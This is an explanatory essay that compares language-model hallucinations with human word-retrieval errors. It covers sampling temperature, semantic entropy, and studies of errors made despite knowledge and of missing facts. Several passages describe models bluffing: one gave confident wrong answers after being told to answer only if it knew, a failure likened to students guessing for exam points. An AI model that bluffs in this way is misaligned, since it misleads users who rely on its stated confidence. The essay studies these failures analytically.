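# Are hallucinations retrieval failures or generation noise? Evidence from language models and from human speech

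## How people and language models get from a question to a word

A large language model is a program that takes in a text and computes which words are likely to come next. Chatbots run on such models, and they sometimes present plausible false statements as fact, which researchers call hallucinations. Their cause is disputed. One explanation is the random draw by which a model picks its words. Another is that the model lacks the fact or has learned a falsehood. A third is that the model often contains the fact, but the question doesn't bring it out. Psychologists have spent decades studying a related problem in people, who say the wrong word for things they know well and get stuck on names they are sure they know.

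*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example question "Which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model and a contestant in a pub quiz both answer "The Stone Roses". The contestant may have had "Oasis" on the tip of the tongue, or may never have heard of the club. Marking the answer wrong doesn't distinguish between these causes, and the same is true for the model. Finding out what went wrong requires some knowledge of the steps between the question and the word.

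### From a question to a token

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to compute a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, based on the text so far. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text.

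The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how this produces an answer to a factual question. After a prompt asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the token "Charles" should be very likely, and once it has been added to the text, "Darwin" should be the most likely continuation. The model does not look up the author in a separate step. Whatever its weights hold about Darwin, which researchers call parametric knowledge, can affect the answer only through these probabilities.

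Picking the token is called decoding, and most systems do it by a weighted random draw. A number called the temperature, written τ, sets how adventurous the draw is. With $u_i$ for the logit of token *i*, the probability of that token is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for":

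| Token | Logit | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

At a high temperature, the four words are almost equally likely. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top word's probability approaches 1, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Greedy decoding tends to produce generic, repetitive text, so chatbots mostly sample instead.

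The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(u_i-u_j)/\tau}$, so changing the temperature changes how much more likely one token is than the other, but never which of them is more likely. Lowering the temperature makes the top-scoring token more likely to be drawn, whether that token is "Oasis" or the name of a wrong band. It can therefore reduce only sampling noise, which is the part of a model's error that comes from the draw and not from the probabilities.

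Greedy decoding can also miss the most probable answer, because it picks one token at a time. In an invented example, a model gives the correct answer, Oasis, a probability of 0.4, The Stone Roses 0.3, The Smiths 0.2 and The Fall 0.1. The three wrong names all begin with "The", so the probability of that first token is 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6. Greedy decoding picks "The", which rules out Oasis, and then "Stone", which now has a probability of 0.5. The output is wrong even though the correct answer was the most probable one and no token was drawn at random.

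Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but the answers from commercial services still vary. Willison (2025) relays an explanation from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that servers process many requests in one batch and the results vary because the batch size changes with the load. Getting two different answers at temperature zero therefore does not necessarily mean that random sampling was on.

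### From a concept to a spoken word

*A theory of lexical access in speech production* (Levelt, Roelofs and Meyer, 1999) sets out what became the standard account of how people produce words. The speaker prepares a concept, selects a word for it, retrieves the word's parts and sounds, turns these into a plan for moving the mouth, and articulates the word, with each stage feeding the next. People produce two or three words a second in fluent speech, and can begin to name a clear picture within 600 milliseconds of seeing it.

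In the second stage, the speaker selects a lemma, an entry that holds a word's meaning and grammar but not its sounds. *Beyond behavior*, a 2026 review of communication aids for adults, still uses this two-step model, with "gift" as its example. The concept activates the lemma for "gift", but a related lemma, such as "balloon", may also become active and compete with it. The speaker retrieves the sounds of "gift" only after this competition ends. Theorists agree on the order of the steps but disagree about whether the sounds can influence the choice of lemma.

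Word retrieval can stop halfway. *Tip-of-the-Tongue States Yield Language Insights* (American Scientist, 2008) describes a host at a party who turns to introduce a coworker and cannot produce the coworker's name, despite knowing exactly who the person is. On the usual account, the speaker has retrieved the lemma but not its sounds, which is why the tip-of-the-tongue state comes with such a strong feeling of knowing.

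Answering the quiz question takes more than naming a picture, because the contestant first has to remember which band it was. The staged account starts only after that. The contestant can therefore get stuck on the fact of which band played there, or on the name, as when they remember the band with the two quarrelling brothers but not what it was called. A language model has no stage at which it retrieves sounds, and no part of it corresponds neatly to the lemma. It also always produces some token, because the probabilities add up to one whatever the weights contain. It can produce the words "I don't know", but only if they are selected over the other candidates.

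### Five places where an answer can fail

With both routes laid out, the wrong answer about the Boardwalk club could have at least five explanations.

1. The fact is missing. The model's training text did not contain it, or the weights did not retain it. The contestant has never heard of the club.
2. A falsehood sits where the fact should be. The training text had the wrong band, or somebody once told the contestant it was The Stone Roses.
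3. The fact is there, but this question does not lead to it. The contestant could say at once where Oasis first played, and still draws a blank when the question starts from the club.
4. The right answer is among the live candidates, and another one comes out. The model's draw lands on a less probable band. The contestant means to say "Oasis" and says something else.
5. The right response was "I don't know", and a band's name came out anyway. In the quiz, that is a bluff.

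The short names for these are a missing fact, a stored falsehood, a recall failure, a selection error and a failure to abstain. An error on a missing fact is also called an encoding failure.

Telling a missing fact from a recall failure is hard from the outside, since both produce a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues do it with two definitions. They put each question to a model eight times, and *g(q)* is the share of correct answers to question *q* among those that a grader could mark right or wrong. A model encodes a fact if

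$$\exists\, q \in E:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

where *E* holds two tasks that open with the original Wikipedia passage, cut off just before the answer. In one the model completes the sentence, and in the other it answers a question put in the sentence's place. A model knows a fact if

$$\forall\, q \in Q:\ g(q) > 0.5$$

where *Q* holds four questions without the passage, two that run in the direction of the source text and two that run in reverse. One success is enough for encoding, while a single failure is enough to lose the status of knowing. A fact that passes the first test and fails the second counts as a recall failure, provided that it still fails when the model can write out intermediate reasoning first.

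These definitions are sensible but have limits. A fact may be in the weights without either encoding task detecting it, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge. The majority rule also hides most selection errors. If a model gets six of eight answers right, the fact counts as known, and the result doesn't show the two wrong answers.

Selection errors are easier to see when a model answers the same question many times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024) describes a model that was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. The model could plainly produce the right answer, and random sampling helped determine whether it did. Human speech can also depart from what the speaker has in mind, as Stone and Stojnić (2026)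 point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*.

However, an answer that varies between attempts is not always a selection error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Random sampling determined which wrong date the model gave, but there is no sign that the right date was ever a serious candidate. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such arbitrary answers to a lack of knowledge.

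The birthday case is also the clearest example of a failure to abstain. The missing fact explains why the model didn't give the right date, but not why it gave a wrong one when the prompt had asked for an answer only if the model had one. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students who bluff in a written exam, where a guess might earn a point and a blank earns nothing. Failure to abstain, the fifth failure, usually accompanies one of the others, so a single wrong answer can have two causes.

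### What "retrieval or noise?" leaves out

The question "retrieval or noise?" covers recall failures and selection errors. It leaves out missing facts, because there was nothing to retrieve. Widening "retrieval failure" to include them would group together errors with different remedies. Calderon and colleagues expect missing facts to require larger models or more data, and recall failures to require changes to later stages of training. A stored falsehood fits even less well, because the answer is wrong even though retrieval worked and selection introduced no error.

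Part of the difficulty is that "noise" is a loose term. Stone and Stojnić, following an earlier writer, attribute hallucination to a chatbot's algorithm merely sampling from likely text without grounding its output in evidence. This explanation combines a problem with sampling and a problem with what the model makes likely in the first place. Greedy decoding would remove only the sampling problem.

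*HACK* (2025) draws a different distinction, borrowed from earlier work on truthful AI, between answers that depart from what the model internally holds and answers that are false, whatever the model holds. Recall failures and selection errors belong to the first group. A stored falsehood belongs to the second, since the answer matches what the model holds. The distinction is useful for deciding which errors a more "honest" model could avoid, but it requires some way of finding out what a model holds, which is a large part of what researchers disagree about.

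### Hallucination and confabulation

Researchers define "hallucination" inconsistently, which makes the question harder to answer. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

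In its older technical sense, "hallucination" meant output that was unfaithful to a source text, such as a summary with a detail that the original lacks. Kalai and colleagues keep a version of this sense in their term "intrinsic hallucination", which means output that contradicts the user's prompt. For example, when asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three in ten separate trials. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world.

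Whether an error comes from storage, recall or the random draw of a word is a question about extrinsic hallucinations, and it is clearest when the model answers from memory, without a search engine or a supplied document. If the fact is already in the input, a wrong summary is poor evidence about what the weights contain. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) draws the same boundary. It reports that leading models without external tools still give wrong answers to short questions that have a clear answer, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect*. It also reserves the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would not count.

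The technical senses of "confabulation" partly contradict each other. In medicine, it refers to false accounts that patients, often with brain damage, give to fill gaps in memory without intending to deceive. The *Nature* paper on semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, uses the word for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. It explicitly excludes errors that a model repeats because they were in its training data. Kim and colleagues use the word for errors that persist through every rephrasing, instruction and decoding setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, a term for human errors such as saying that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark despite knowing it was Noah.

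| Case | Confabulation as an arbitrary error | Confabulation as a persistent error |
|---|---|---|
| Sotorasib: right on some runs, wrong on others | Yes | No, a semantic illusion |
| A common misconception, repeated on every run | No | Yes |
| The birthday: a different wrong date each time | Yes | Yes, if no rephrasing brings out the right date |

The persistent sense of "confabulation" is closer to the clinical one, which involves a gap in memory, but it also includes misconceptions, which involve no gap. A finding about "confabulations" in one sense can easily be false in the other.

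## The view that hallucinations are noise in generation

A confabulation in the arbitrary sense can change when only the random seed changes, which is the number that starts a program's sequence of random draws. This suggests the simplest account of hallucination, that the model's probabilities were good enough but an unlucky draw produced a wrong answer. In human speech, noise may enter while words are still competing to be selected. A language model's only deliberate randomness comes after the weights have produced the probabilities, so researchers can turn it off and observe the effect.

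If hallucinations are noise in generation, wrong answers should vary from one attempt to the next, and greedy decoding should remove most of them. Wrong answers do vary a great deal, but many remain under greedy decoding, and simple arithmetic explains why.

### Measuring variation in meaning

The best evidence for the noise view comes from semantic entropy. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues developed the measure further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to catch confabulations without knowing the right answers. Counting different answers isn't enough, because one answer can come in many wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Their procedure therefore has three steps:

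1. Put the question to the model ten times at temperature 1, changing only the seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups, which is a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

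With *x* for the question, *s* for a single answer and *c* for a group of answers with the same meaning, the formulas are

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x)$$

Nobody can list every possible answer, so the sum covers only the groups that appear in the ten samples. When a model's probabilities are unavailable, a simpler version uses each group's share of the ten answers. Suppose six answers correctly name the protein variant that sotorasib targets and four name the same wrong one. The semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4), or about 0.67. If all ten answers agree, it is 0, and if all ten disagree, it is ln 10, or about 2.30.

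Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 30 combinations of model and task, using open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy over the exact wording averaged 0.69. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70, and a classifier they trained on the model's internal activity scored 0.69.

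The measure misses any error that the model repeats every time, and it raises false alarms when the grouping is too fine. One model's answers dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 on some attempts and to 1 October 1998 on others. Both were right, but the procedure counted them as different meanings and flagged a confabulation. The trained classifier can in principle detect repeated errors too, yet it did worse than the measure. Farquhar and colleagues infer from this that arbitrary errors were a principal kind of error in these models. That inference is reasonable, although the classifier may simply have been weak, since it had only 400 training questions per dataset.

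This result supports the noise view less than it seems to. Farquhar and colleagues used the ten answers at temperature 1 only to compute the entropy. To judge whether the model was right, they took one more answer at temperature 0.1, where random sampling matters much less. Variation at temperature 1 therefore predicted mistakes that the models also made with very little randomness, and chance can't explain most of them. Farquhar and colleagues themselves attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge and treat the variation as a symptom.

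### Turning the randomness down

Other researchers have changed the decoding directly. In an early study, *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had models continue a sentence using either greedy decoding or nucleus sampling. Nucleus sampling draws each token at random from the most probable ones, in this case just enough of them to cover 90% of the probability. The error rate was the share of names in the continuations that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. After a true opening sentence, the largest model, with 530 billion parameters, had an error rate of 33.3% with sampling and 20.9% with greedy decoding. The smallest, with 126 million, had rates of 63.7% and 48.6%.

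Drops of 12 to 15 points are what the noise view predicts, because a single unlucky token can make a true sentence false, as when 1961 becomes 1962 in a sentence about Barack Obama's birth. But greedy decoding also made the text more repetitive. A measure of repetitive endings rose from 0.1% to 15.9% in the largest model, which continued a sentence about lung cancer by repeating the same American Cancer Society estimate. Some of the gain in accuracy may have come from this repetition, since a text that repeats one safe sentence has fewer chances to include an error.

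Lee and colleagues also looked at the errors that remained under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. The model credited the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. It also stated, falsely, that Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister. The researchers attribute such errors to wrong associations between names that appear in similar contexts in the training text.

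They tried two remedies, one for the draw and one for the probabilities. The first lets the draw range widely at the start of a sentence and narrows it as the sentence goes on. The reasoning is that "Samuel Witwer's father is" can't yet be false, while the words that follow can. If *p* is the share of probability that the draw may cover at the first token, the share at token *t* is

$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

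where λ sets how fast the range narrows and ω is a floor. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one version of this cut the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding and with much less repetition.

The other remedy was further training on Wikipedia, with the article's title in front of each sentence and the training signal limited to the second half of the sentence. The largest model's error rate then fell from 33.3% to 18.3% with ordinary nucleus sampling still on. That is lower than the original model's error rate with greedy decoding, so changing the probabilities reduced errors more than removing random sampling did. The comparison is imperfect because the retrained model's output was also less varied, which gave random sampling fewer chances to cause errors.

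Two years later, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, found a similar trade-off. They wrote 95 questions with short lists of answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and prompted models for 25 items. As they raised the temperature, the open research model Pythia-12B repeated itself less but gave fewer correct items and more invented ones. They suggest that correct items are lost because random sampling can skip the most likely token. If the first token of a correct item has a probability of 0.51, greedy decoding always picks it, while random sampling skips it about half the time.

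Most of their experiments used greedy decoding, but the models still hallucinated. In one experiment, the researchers asked about people who don't exist, such as which manga a made-up artist called Haru Tanemura had drawn. These questions had no right answer that random sampling could have replaced with a wrong one. None of the Pythia models declined to answer. Invented items made up about 15% of the output in models with under a billion parameters and over 30% in larger ones.

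The position of the errors is also hard to explain as noise. Models tended to list correct items first, then invented ones, then repeats, and Ivgi and colleagues saw this order whatever the decoding method. If every draw carried the same risk of error, the invented items would be scattered through the list. Asking for 25 items encourages models to invent some once they run out of correct ones, but when the researchers dropped the number from the prompt, the larger Pythia models still invented more than the smaller ones.

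Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025) ran the most direct temperature experiment in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*. For each of five models, they collected 1,000 questions from each of three datasets that the model answered correctly at temperature 0. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature step from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy fell steadily for every model and dataset. The small Llama models lost over 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and the larger of two Qwen models held up better.

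Names of people were the most fragile answers, and numbers the most stable. Fastowski and colleagues suspect that names are more fragile because they take more tokens, and the arithmetic supports this. If each token has a 95% chance of being right, a one-token answer is right 95% of the time, but a four-token name is right only 81% of the time.

However, the study included only questions that the model got right at temperature 0, so sampling could lower accuracy but hardly raise it. Measuring the overall effect of sampling would also require questions that the model gets wrong at temperature 0 but sometimes gets right when sampling.

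### Splitting an error between the draw and the distribution

Take an invented model that has to name the capitals of Canada and Australia, with each city as a single token. For Canada, it gives Ottawa a probability of 0.6, Toronto 0.3 and Montreal 0.1. For Australia, it gives Sydney 0.6, the correct Canberra 0.3 and Melbourne 0.1. At temperature 1 the model draws from these probabilities as they stand. At other temperatures the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales, which gives these error rates:

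| Temperature | Error on Canada | Error on Australia | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 22% | 80% | 51% |
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 53% | 67% | 60% |

Going from temperature 1 to greedy decoding cures the error on Canada and fixes the error on Australia in place. The average falls by only 5 points. In general, if $p_i$ is the probability of the right answer to question *i*, and $w_i$ is 1 when the greedy answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then over *n* questions

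$$\text{sampling noise} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - p_i)\ -\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i$$

In the example, sampling noise is 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.05. The other 0.50 comes from the probabilities themselves. Sampling noise can be negative if the right answer is often the second most probable.

The net change is small because two larger changes largely cancel out. Switching off the draw lowers the average by 20 points through Canada and raises it by 15 through Australia. The draw can therefore affect individual answers even when a benchmark score hardly changes with temperature, since it may correct about as many answers as it makes wrong.

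The example also shows the limits of semantic entropy. Both questions have answer probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so both have a semantic entropy of about 0.90, even though the model's most likely answer is right for one and wrong for the other. High semantic entropy indicates that the probability is spread over answers with different meanings. Models are often wrong in such cases, but the score doesn't show whether a lower temperature would help. Sampling many answers and taking the most common one doesn't solve the problem either, because it selects the wrong answer, Sydney, as reliably as the right one, Ottawa.

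When answers vary, the probabilities were already spread over several candidates before any draw, so the draw reveals the uncertainty rather than creating it. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* goes further and takes incompatible answers as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief. That fits the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai, but it fits less well when one answer is clearly the most probable, as Ottawa is here. In either case, the noise view does not explain why the probabilities were spread over several answers.

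### Temperature in larger and newer tests

The largest test of temperature so far had a similar result. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) ran 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, eight times each, using 172 billion tokens in total. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI, and the test imitates a business use by having models answer questions from a set of computer-generated documents. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60% of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware.

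With four settings, temperature 0 would come out best about a quarter of the time by luck, so 60% suggests a real advantage, though usually a small one. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the median gap between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 percentage points, though a few models had gaps of about 8. The gap between the best and worst models was over 70 points.

Roig also reports that in most combinations, higher temperatures reduced fabrication, meaning specific answers about things the documents don't contain. This finding deserves some doubt. One of the three higher settings did best in 53% of combinations, but since only one of the four settings was temperature 0, chance alone would have produced that result about 75% of the time. The finding that greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself endlessly is better supported. With 200,000 tokens of documents, GLM 4.7 failed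 to finish 2.59% of its answers at temperature 0 and 0.05% at temperature 1.

Temperature 0 doesn't remove every source of chance. Roig ran one Qwen model at that setting on two servers of the same type, and it fabricated 24.0% of the time on one and 21.6% on the other. Differences in how servers batch requests could produce a gap like this. A DeepSeek model fabricated 14.4% of the time on one type of hardware and 6.4% on another, and Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software were responsible. Across seven other comparisons between the same two types of hardware, overall accuracy differed by only about 0.6 points on average, which is less than it changed with temperature.

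Temperature had even less effect in tests with harder questions and more capable models. In the benchmark *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), models answered questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding over three turns of conversation, citing sources for their claims. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1. GLM-4.7 had 77.1% at temperature 0, 77.2% at 0.6 and 77.5% at 1. Fan and colleagues call the influence of temperature negligible. Rates within individual subject areas changed by a few percentage points, but in no consistent direction.

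Neither study is a pure test of recall. Roig's models were given the facts. In HalluHard, the models without web search had to rely on memory, but they wrote long answers, and a claim counted as a hallucination if the cited source did not support it, even when the source was real. For these tasks, though, the two studies rule out the idea that setting the temperature to zero would remove most hallucinations.

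Outsiders couldn't run the test properly on some of the newest models in that comparison. Fan and colleagues had no way to set the temperature of the GPT-5 models. For Gemini 3, Google strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0 and warned that lower values could cause looping or worse performance. These are reasoning models, or can run as such, so they write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Each step involves its own draws, so the final answer depends on many draws instead of one from a single set of probabilities. This makes the split in the Canada and Australia example much harder to measure.

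### How one wrong token can lead to more

Defenders of the noise view can reply that an error sampled by chance may do more damage than its own probability suggests, because the model computes every later token from text that now contains the error. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues described this effect as "snowballing", in which a model that has stated a wrong fact becomes more likely to produce a false explanation supporting it. If snowballing is common, a small amount of randomness early in an answer could cause a large share of the later errors, and those errors might look quite certain.

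Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, deliberately produced a version of the effect. They tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each model questions it had answered correctly in all six earlier attempts. Before each question, they placed three other questions with wrong answers, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. The models then got between 11% and 24% of the questions wrong.

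Something similar happens in longer conversations. Fan and colleagues found that when models gave wrong references in their first reply to questions about research papers, they repeated between 4% and 20% of them in later replies. GPT-5.2 had the highest rate, repeating 34 of 166. Hallucination rates also rose from turn to turn in the three subjects that required citations, but fell in coding, perhaps because the questions became narrower as the conversation went on.

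But snowballing can start without a random draw. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers supplied the wrong answers, and the models then answered with greedy decoding. A mistake made under greedy decoding, such as Sydney, would start it just as well. A run of wrong answers might also cause more errors by setting up a pattern of false answers that the most probable continuation follows. Snowballing explains how an error spreads through a text, but not what caused the first error. It also means that a count of wrong statements can overstate the number of separate failures.

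### Certain errors about facts the model can produce

Uncertain probabilities can explain many hallucinations, whether or not the model samples its answers at random, but they can't explain why a model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer, especially when it answers the same question correctly under another prompt. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for such errors.

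The researchers first checked what the model knew, using the same method as the 2024 study. After seeing three example questions with answers, the model answered each question six times, once greedily and five times at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers kept a question only if all six answers matched the expected one. They then asked it again with a different introduction and a single example, and the model answered greedily. They counted a wrong answer at this stage as a hallucination despite knowledge.

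They used two introductions. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. The other contains deliberate typos and describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test. Alice is smarter, but Bob will give the answers. He only needs to pass, and guessing is better than leaving a blank.

For each answer they measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that token and the runner-up, and semantic entropy. To separate certain from uncertain answers, they chose the threshold that makes the fewest mistakes when one treats certain answers as right and uncertain ones as wrong. With *C* for the certainty of an answer, the threshold is

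$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big[\,\#\{\text{wrong answers with } C > t\} + \#\{\text{right answers with } C < t\}\,\big]$$

They computed the threshold on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Using the natural proportions, in which wrong answers are rare, would have lowered it and made more of the errors look certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations despite knowledge were above the threshold. In the base version of Mistral, with the child's introduction, about 20% had a first-token probability above 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% were above 0.9. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with 9 billion.

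These percentages are shares of a small group of errors. The base Mistral model made 691 such errors on 19,607 TriviaQA trivia questions that it had passed, so it made certain errors on about 0.7% of those questions. Since 60% to 90% of the errors fell below the certainty threshold, the link between hallucination and uncertainty holds for most of them. The certain errors matter because no method that relies on uncertainty can detect or prevent them. Semantic entropy misses them, and lowering the temperature makes them more likely.

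Simhi and colleagues tested whether the certain errors were just a few cases misclassified by an imperfect measure by comparing the questions that produced them under the two introductions. They calculated the overlap by dividing the number of questions on both lists by the number on at least one. For the base Llama model on TriviaQA, the overlap was 27%, against 4% for random selections of the same size from the model's errors. Every model and dataset showed the same pattern, with all three measures of certainty.

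The errors are clearly not flukes, but errors made with low certainty also recur. When the researchers took the same number of the least certain errors instead, the overlap for Llama was still 18%. The difference was larger in the instruction-trained models. For Mistral, for example, the overlap was 36% for high-certainty errors and 14% for the least certain ones. The same questions therefore tend to cause the same kind of trouble under both introductions, which is hard to explain by chance at either level of certainty.

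The introductions themselves may cause the errors. This is an obvious suspicion for Alice and Bob, because Bob is the weaker student and is free to guess, so a wrong answer is a plausible way to continue the story. The model's certainty might then be about what Bob would say. The child's introduction has no such character, but it might still call for a simpler answer.

One introduction in the 2024 study serves as a control because it only told the models, in various wordings, to give factual and precise answers. Simhi and colleagues still found errors on 4% to 12% of the questions that the models had earlier answered correctly. Mistral, for example, had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean but now put it in the Pacific. The error rate with the Alice-and-Bob introduction was less than 3 percentage points higher in every case, so role-play can explain only a small part of the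 errors.

It could explain more of the errors made with certainty, because the 2025 study measured certainty only with the child's and the students' introductions. The change from three examples to one may also have contributed, even with the plain instruction.

These results suggest that the arbitrariness comes from the prompt's wording rather than from random sampling. A model's answer can change with wording that should be irrelevant, yet be perfectly stable under any one wording. Standard semantic entropy can't detect this because it keeps the wording fixed, although Farquhar and colleagues suggested extending it to rephrased questions. In the 2024 study, adding an instruction to be factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer. On questions that the models had failed on all six attempts, the same instruction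 produced the right answer at most 3% of the time. We would expect this difference if the weights contain some facts that the prompt fails to elicit.

Some of the errors made with certainty may be correct answers. Simhi and colleagues print six examples, and two are doubtful. Gemma correctly answered "species richness" when asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, but the dataset expected "biodiversity". Another model named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*, which is right for the 2018 series, but the dataset expected June Lockhart, from the original. The researchers discarded between 10% and 45% of the candidate errors to remove synonyms and near matches, but such filters can't catch these cases. A model is likely to be certain of a correct answer that was marked wrong, so mislabelling probably makes the 10% to 40% figure somewhat too high.

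Other examples are plain mistakes. When asked which gas concentrated hydrochloric acid gives off, a Llama model gave "hydrogen gas" a probability of 0.98, though it had earlier given the correct answer, "hydrogen chloride", six times out of six. With a probability that high, random sampling can hardly explain the error.

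## The view that hallucinations come from missing or false knowledge

When random sampling can't explain an error, the model's probabilities are wrong. One explanation is that the training text never contained the fact, or contained a falsehood. This is a poor explanation for the error on the hydrochloric acid question, because the model had earlier answered it correctly, but a much better one for an error about a private person's birthday.

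In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues gave the missing-fact explanation a mathematical form. Their argument concerns base models, which are produced by pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a program adjusts a model's weights to predict a huge body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will usually produce errors even if its training text contains none.

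### From judging statements to generating them

The proof compares generating a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true, a task called Is-It-Valid. Half the statements come from the training text, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any base model can do this task by accepting statements to which it assigns a probability above 1/|ℰ|, where ℰ is the set of plausible errors, and rejecting the rest.

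Let 𝒱 be the set of valid statements, err the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv the share of statements that it misjudges. Then

$$\text{err} \ \geq\ 2\cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The factor of two comes from comparing how much each misjudgement counts in the two tasks. If the model accepts a false statement, that statement makes up 1/(2|ℰ|) of the Is-It-Valid task, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|ℰ|, which is more than twice as much. If the model rejects a true statement, it has given it too little probability. The missing probability must go to other statements, and nearly all the statements below the threshold are false.

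The two other terms weaken the bound. The ratio |𝒱|/|ℰ| is small when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the model gave those statements 70% of its probability when they made up 60% of the text, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training adjusts the model to make such improvements.

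### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. If a person never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than chance at classifying a proposed birthday as right or wrong, so err_iiv is 1/2 and the bound on generation errors is close to 100%. The overall error rate then depends on how often such people come up.

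Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text has 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't give that person's birthday. The chance that the next statement concerns somebody new should therefore be about 20%, and a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

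The full version, for *N* training examples and a share *sr* of facts that appear once, holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} + \delta \ \geq\ sr - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Here *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The last term allows for chance in the sample, and it can be large when the sample is small. With *sr* at 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for one million. For 10,000 examples it gives a negative number, which is no useful minimum because an error rate can't be below zero.

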